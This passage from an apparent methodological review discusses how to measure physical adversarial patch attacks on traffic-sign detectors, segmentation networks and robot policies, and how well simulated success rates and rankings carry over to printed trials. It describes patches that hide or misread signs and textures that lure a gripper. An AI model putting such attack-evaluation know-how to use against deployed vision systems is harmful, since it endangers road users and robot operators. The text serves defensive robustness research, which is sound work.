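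The number of photographs depends on how precisely the team wants to know the success rate. For a rate p and a margin of error E, at 95 per cent confidence, the usual formula is

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2}.$$

For a rate near 50 per cent and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives

$$n=\frac{3.84\times 0.5\times 0.5}{0.10^2}\approx 96.$$

Each condition needs its own 96 captures, so testing three distances at three light levels would take 864. Measuring the difference between two printed patches to the same precision takes about 192 captures of each, or often fewer if the photographer tests both from the same positions. With 30 captures of a single condition, the margin of error is about 18 points.

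The formula assumes that captures are independent, but neighbouring frames from one approach to a sign are not. Shrestha and colleagues allow for this dependence in their simulated results. Their evaluation set has 2,534 views but only three vehicles, so they calculate uncertainty by resampling vehicles instead of views. The resulting intervals are wide, which seems right for a sample of three.

Their printed decals never succeeded. When all n trials fail, the highest success rate still compatible with the result, at 95 per cent confidence, is

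$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

Shrestha and colleagues report an upper limit of 13.3 per cent on the decal's real success rate, which corresponds to 21 trials that all failed. A decal with the simulated success rate of 12.1 per cent would fail 21 times in a row about 7 per cent of the time. The trial therefore can't establish that the real rate is lower than the simulated one, and they don't claim that it does. Three more failures would have brought the limit below 12.1 per cent.

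### Three kinds of agreement

A simulator can match physical trials on success rates, on the ranking of attacks or defences, or on the outcome for each image, and each kind of match supports a different decision.

| What agrees | Decision it supports |
|---|---|
| Success rates | Estimating how often a patch would work under the tested conditions |
| Ranking | Choosing between defences, or choosing which patches are worth printing |
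| Outcome on each matched image | Finding the distances and angles at which a system needs a repair or another sensor |

If three attacks succeed 80, 60 and 40 per cent of the time in simulation and 40, 30 and 20 per cent in physical trials, the simulation gets every rate wrong but ranks the attacks correctly. Rates can also agree when individual outcomes do not, so the near-perfect overall match that Yuan and Zhang report for AdvScene does not show how many photographs it predicted correctly. REAP's realism test compared pixels and corners, so it did not measure agreement in success rates, rankings or individual outcomes.

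A high share of matching outcomes can be misleading. If a patch succeeds in 90 per cent of renders and 90 per cent of photographs, the outcomes would agree 82 per cent of the time even if they were unrelated. Researchers should also report how many pairs fooled the model only in the render and how many only in the photograph. For a safety test, the pairs that fooled it only in the photograph are more worrying.

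Few studies seem to be designed to test whether attacks rank the same in simulation and in physical trials, although some papers report enough figures to check. RAUCA beat ACTIVE against YOLOv3 both in CARLA and on scale models. In R-PGA's trials, GRAC beat ACTIVE in CARLA but lost to it on the model car.

*SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is another case, although its digital test pastes patches onto dataset images instead of rendering them. The patch goes on a traffic sign and should have no effect until coloured light shines on it. One colour hides the sign from a detector, and another makes the detector misread it. The team printed the patches at 50 by 50 centimetres and tested them with a small unmanned vehicle on a campus road. The table gives success rates as percentages.

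| Effect | Test | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign hidden | Pasted | 95.6 | 91.2 | 90.6 |
| Sign hidden | Printed | 98.9 | 96.7 | 96.1 |
| Sign misread | Pasted | 91.8 | 75.4 | 85.1 |
| Sign misread | Printed | 60.2 | 58.8 | 69.2 |
| Both | Pasted | 85.9 | 71.9 | 80.3 |
| Both | Printed | 45.5 | 48.7 | 36.7 |

For hiding, the detectors rank in the same order in both tests. For misreading, Faster R-CNN moves from second place to first, and for the combined attack, YOLOv5 moves from last to first. The combined figures for printed patches are puzzling. If the two effects worked on 69.2 and 96.1 per cent of the same Faster R-CNN frames, both must have worked on at least 65.3 per cent, but the reported figure is 36.7 per cent. The rows may count different frames, so the change in the combined ranking is weak evidence. The agreement on hiding is also weak evidence,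 because the printed rates differ by less than three points and the order of three detectors would match by chance one time in six.

Accuracy in the control condition, with the patch in place but no coloured light, also fell, from 95.4–100 per cent in the digital test to 83.8–93.7 per cent on the road. Some of the drop in attack success may therefore reflect frames in which the detector would have been wrong even without the light.

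### Recent trials on robots and in traffic scenes

In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compare simulation and reality more directly. They attacked a visuomotor policy, a network that turns images from a camera on a robot's wrist into movements. The attack uses a cube or cylinder with an adversarial texture meant to lure the gripper away from its real target. They ran 500 simulated episodes for each setting. In each of two real environments, they ran 30 trials per object, combining five gripper starting positions with six object positions. The table shows how often the gripper came within ten centimetres of the adversarial object.

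| Environment and object | Simulation | Real robot | Real successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, cube | 71.6% | 60.0% | 18 of 30 |
| A, cylinder | 76.2% | 73.3% | 22 of 30 |
| B, cube | 72.8% | 50.0% | 15 of 30 |
| B, cylinder | 75.4% | 53.3% | 16 of 30 |

On average, the attack succeeded in 74 per cent of simulated episodes and 59 per cent of real trials. The cylinder beat the cube in both environments, in simulation and on the real robot, although its lead on the robot in environment B was a single trial. The simulated average was about 74 per cent in each environment, while the real rates were 67 per cent in A and 52 per cent in B. With 60 real trials in each environment, that 15-point difference could be due to chance.

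Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to lighting, shadows and print quality, but did not test these causes separately. In further trials in environment A, the success rate was 50 to 57 per cent under five steady light settings and fell to 37 per cent when the light kept changing. These results suggest that changing light is more worth isolating as a cause than brightness.

The reported rates include the failed trials, which is a strength. However, the paper gives no success rate for the real robot without the adversarial object, whereas the simulated episodes began only from positions where the policy normally succeeded. The robot might therefore have missed the proper target in some trials even without the adversarial object. Ordinary policy errors are a less likely explanation for the gripper moving to the wrong object, but trials with a plain cube in the same positions would have shown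 whether they were the cause.

There is less physical evidence for vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents results under the headings "simulated" and "physical", but both sets come from LIBERO, a robot simulator. The headings indicate whether each patch was made using simulated episodes or recordings of real robots.

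Against one version of the OpenVLA model, a patch made from simulated data cut the share of completed tasks from 98.25 to 5.75 per cent, while a patch made from real recordings cut it only to 40.25 per cent. The second patch may have been weakened by the move from real to simulated images, but the attackers also used different source models for the two patches. Against π₀, a robot model with a different design, the patch from real recordings did slightly more harm, leaving 83.5 per cent of tasks completed compared with 86.0 per cent for the patch from simulated data. Neither comparison measures how well a patch made from simulated data works against a real robot.

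Lu and colleagues ran three tasks three times each on a physical robot with a patch, and all nine runs failed. They present this as a qualitative test. Even if the runs were independent, the result would be compatible with a true failure rate as low as 72 per cent. They also show successful runs without the patch but don't say how many there were, so it is unknown how much the patch raised the failure rate.

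Attacks on real robots are harder, possibly because real scenes have more clutter, noise and motion blur, and because the robot's smoothing of its movements can partly compensate for a bad command. A sim-to-real gap can therefore exist even when the simulated and real camera images match perfectly. Testing for this gap requires sending the same recorded commands to the simulated robot and the real one.

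*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* presents AdvAD, a patch computed against two detectors at once. In digital tests on COCO images, the patch lowered mean average precision across three detectors to 28.3, compared with 50.5 for a plain white patch. For CARLA and the physical trials, the paper provides only example pictures.

In one of AdvAD's physical tests, the researchers printed whole images that already contained the patch and photographed the prints. This test includes the effects of the printer and camera, but the object and the patch are on the same flat sheet under the same light. In the other test, they put printed patches into real indoor and outdoor scenes. They describe the success rates as consistently high but give no rates, numbers of trials or failed cases. The pictures show that the patch can work after printing,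 but not how often it does. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* criticises physical tests of this kind because isolated successes hide a patch's limits.

### Whether a simulated comparison is still useful

Hingun and colleagues, who built REAP from real photographs, argue that simulators lack the realism needed to predict whether an attack will work. Yuan and Zhang add that a hand-built scene may not match any place where a system will operate.

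Others argue that a simulator can compare attacks fairly even if every success rate is wrong. Shrestha and colleagues cite Lian and colleagues' argument that nobody can fully control outdoor conditions, so physical comparisons often put attacks through different tests. A simulator can give each attack the same light and camera positions.

The critics have the better case so far on absolute rates. The error on Lee and colleagues' robot averaged 15 points and ranged from 3 to 23 across the four settings, so subtracting a fixed amount from the simulated rates would not have corrected them. A developer who needs to know how often a patch will defeat a system has to test the patch physically.

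Rankings are more likely to hold in physical trials, provided that the simulator's errors affect all the candidates about equally, which they may not. For example, a pattern of fine stripes can lose its effect in a blurry camera while one made of large blocks keeps it, and a defence that looks for sharp edges may work well in simulation only because the renderer draws them too sharply. A lead of 40 points is more likely to hold despite such errors than a lead of three.

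Some simulated rankings change when the optimisation is repeated with different random seeds. In their first run, Shrestha and colleagues found that the printable decal beat the unrestricted one on all six ordinary segmentation networks. After three runs with different seeds, it was clearly ahead on three networks, very slightly behind on one, and the result was uncertain on the other two. Repeating the optimisation takes only computing time, and it should come before any physical comparison of attacks with similar simulated results.

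A team with ten candidate defences could reasonably use a simulator to drop those that fail badly, and test the best three with printed patches. It should also test one of the rejected defences the same way. If that defence does well on the road, the simulated ranking was unreliable and the team may have dropped other good candidates.

### What one failure or success can establish

A simulated attack may fail on a vulnerable network because the attacker searched badly or set too hard a task. Shrestha and colleagues tested a printable decal, designed to work on every vehicle, on 24 frames, and it fooled the segmentation network in ten. When they computed a separate printable patch for each frame, with the same size and position, the attack succeeded in all 24, so the network was also vulnerable in the 14 frames where the shared decal failed. A simulated attack may also fail because the simulator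 leaves out something that would help the attacker, such as glare that hides part of a sign.

A successful simulated attack can be just as hard to reproduce physically. Each of those 24 patches had to work in only one frame, from one position, and the optimisation did not include the effects of printing. Shrestha and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit, not a practical attack. A patch that works after printing may still not cause an accident, for example if the car detects a stop sign late but has room to brake.
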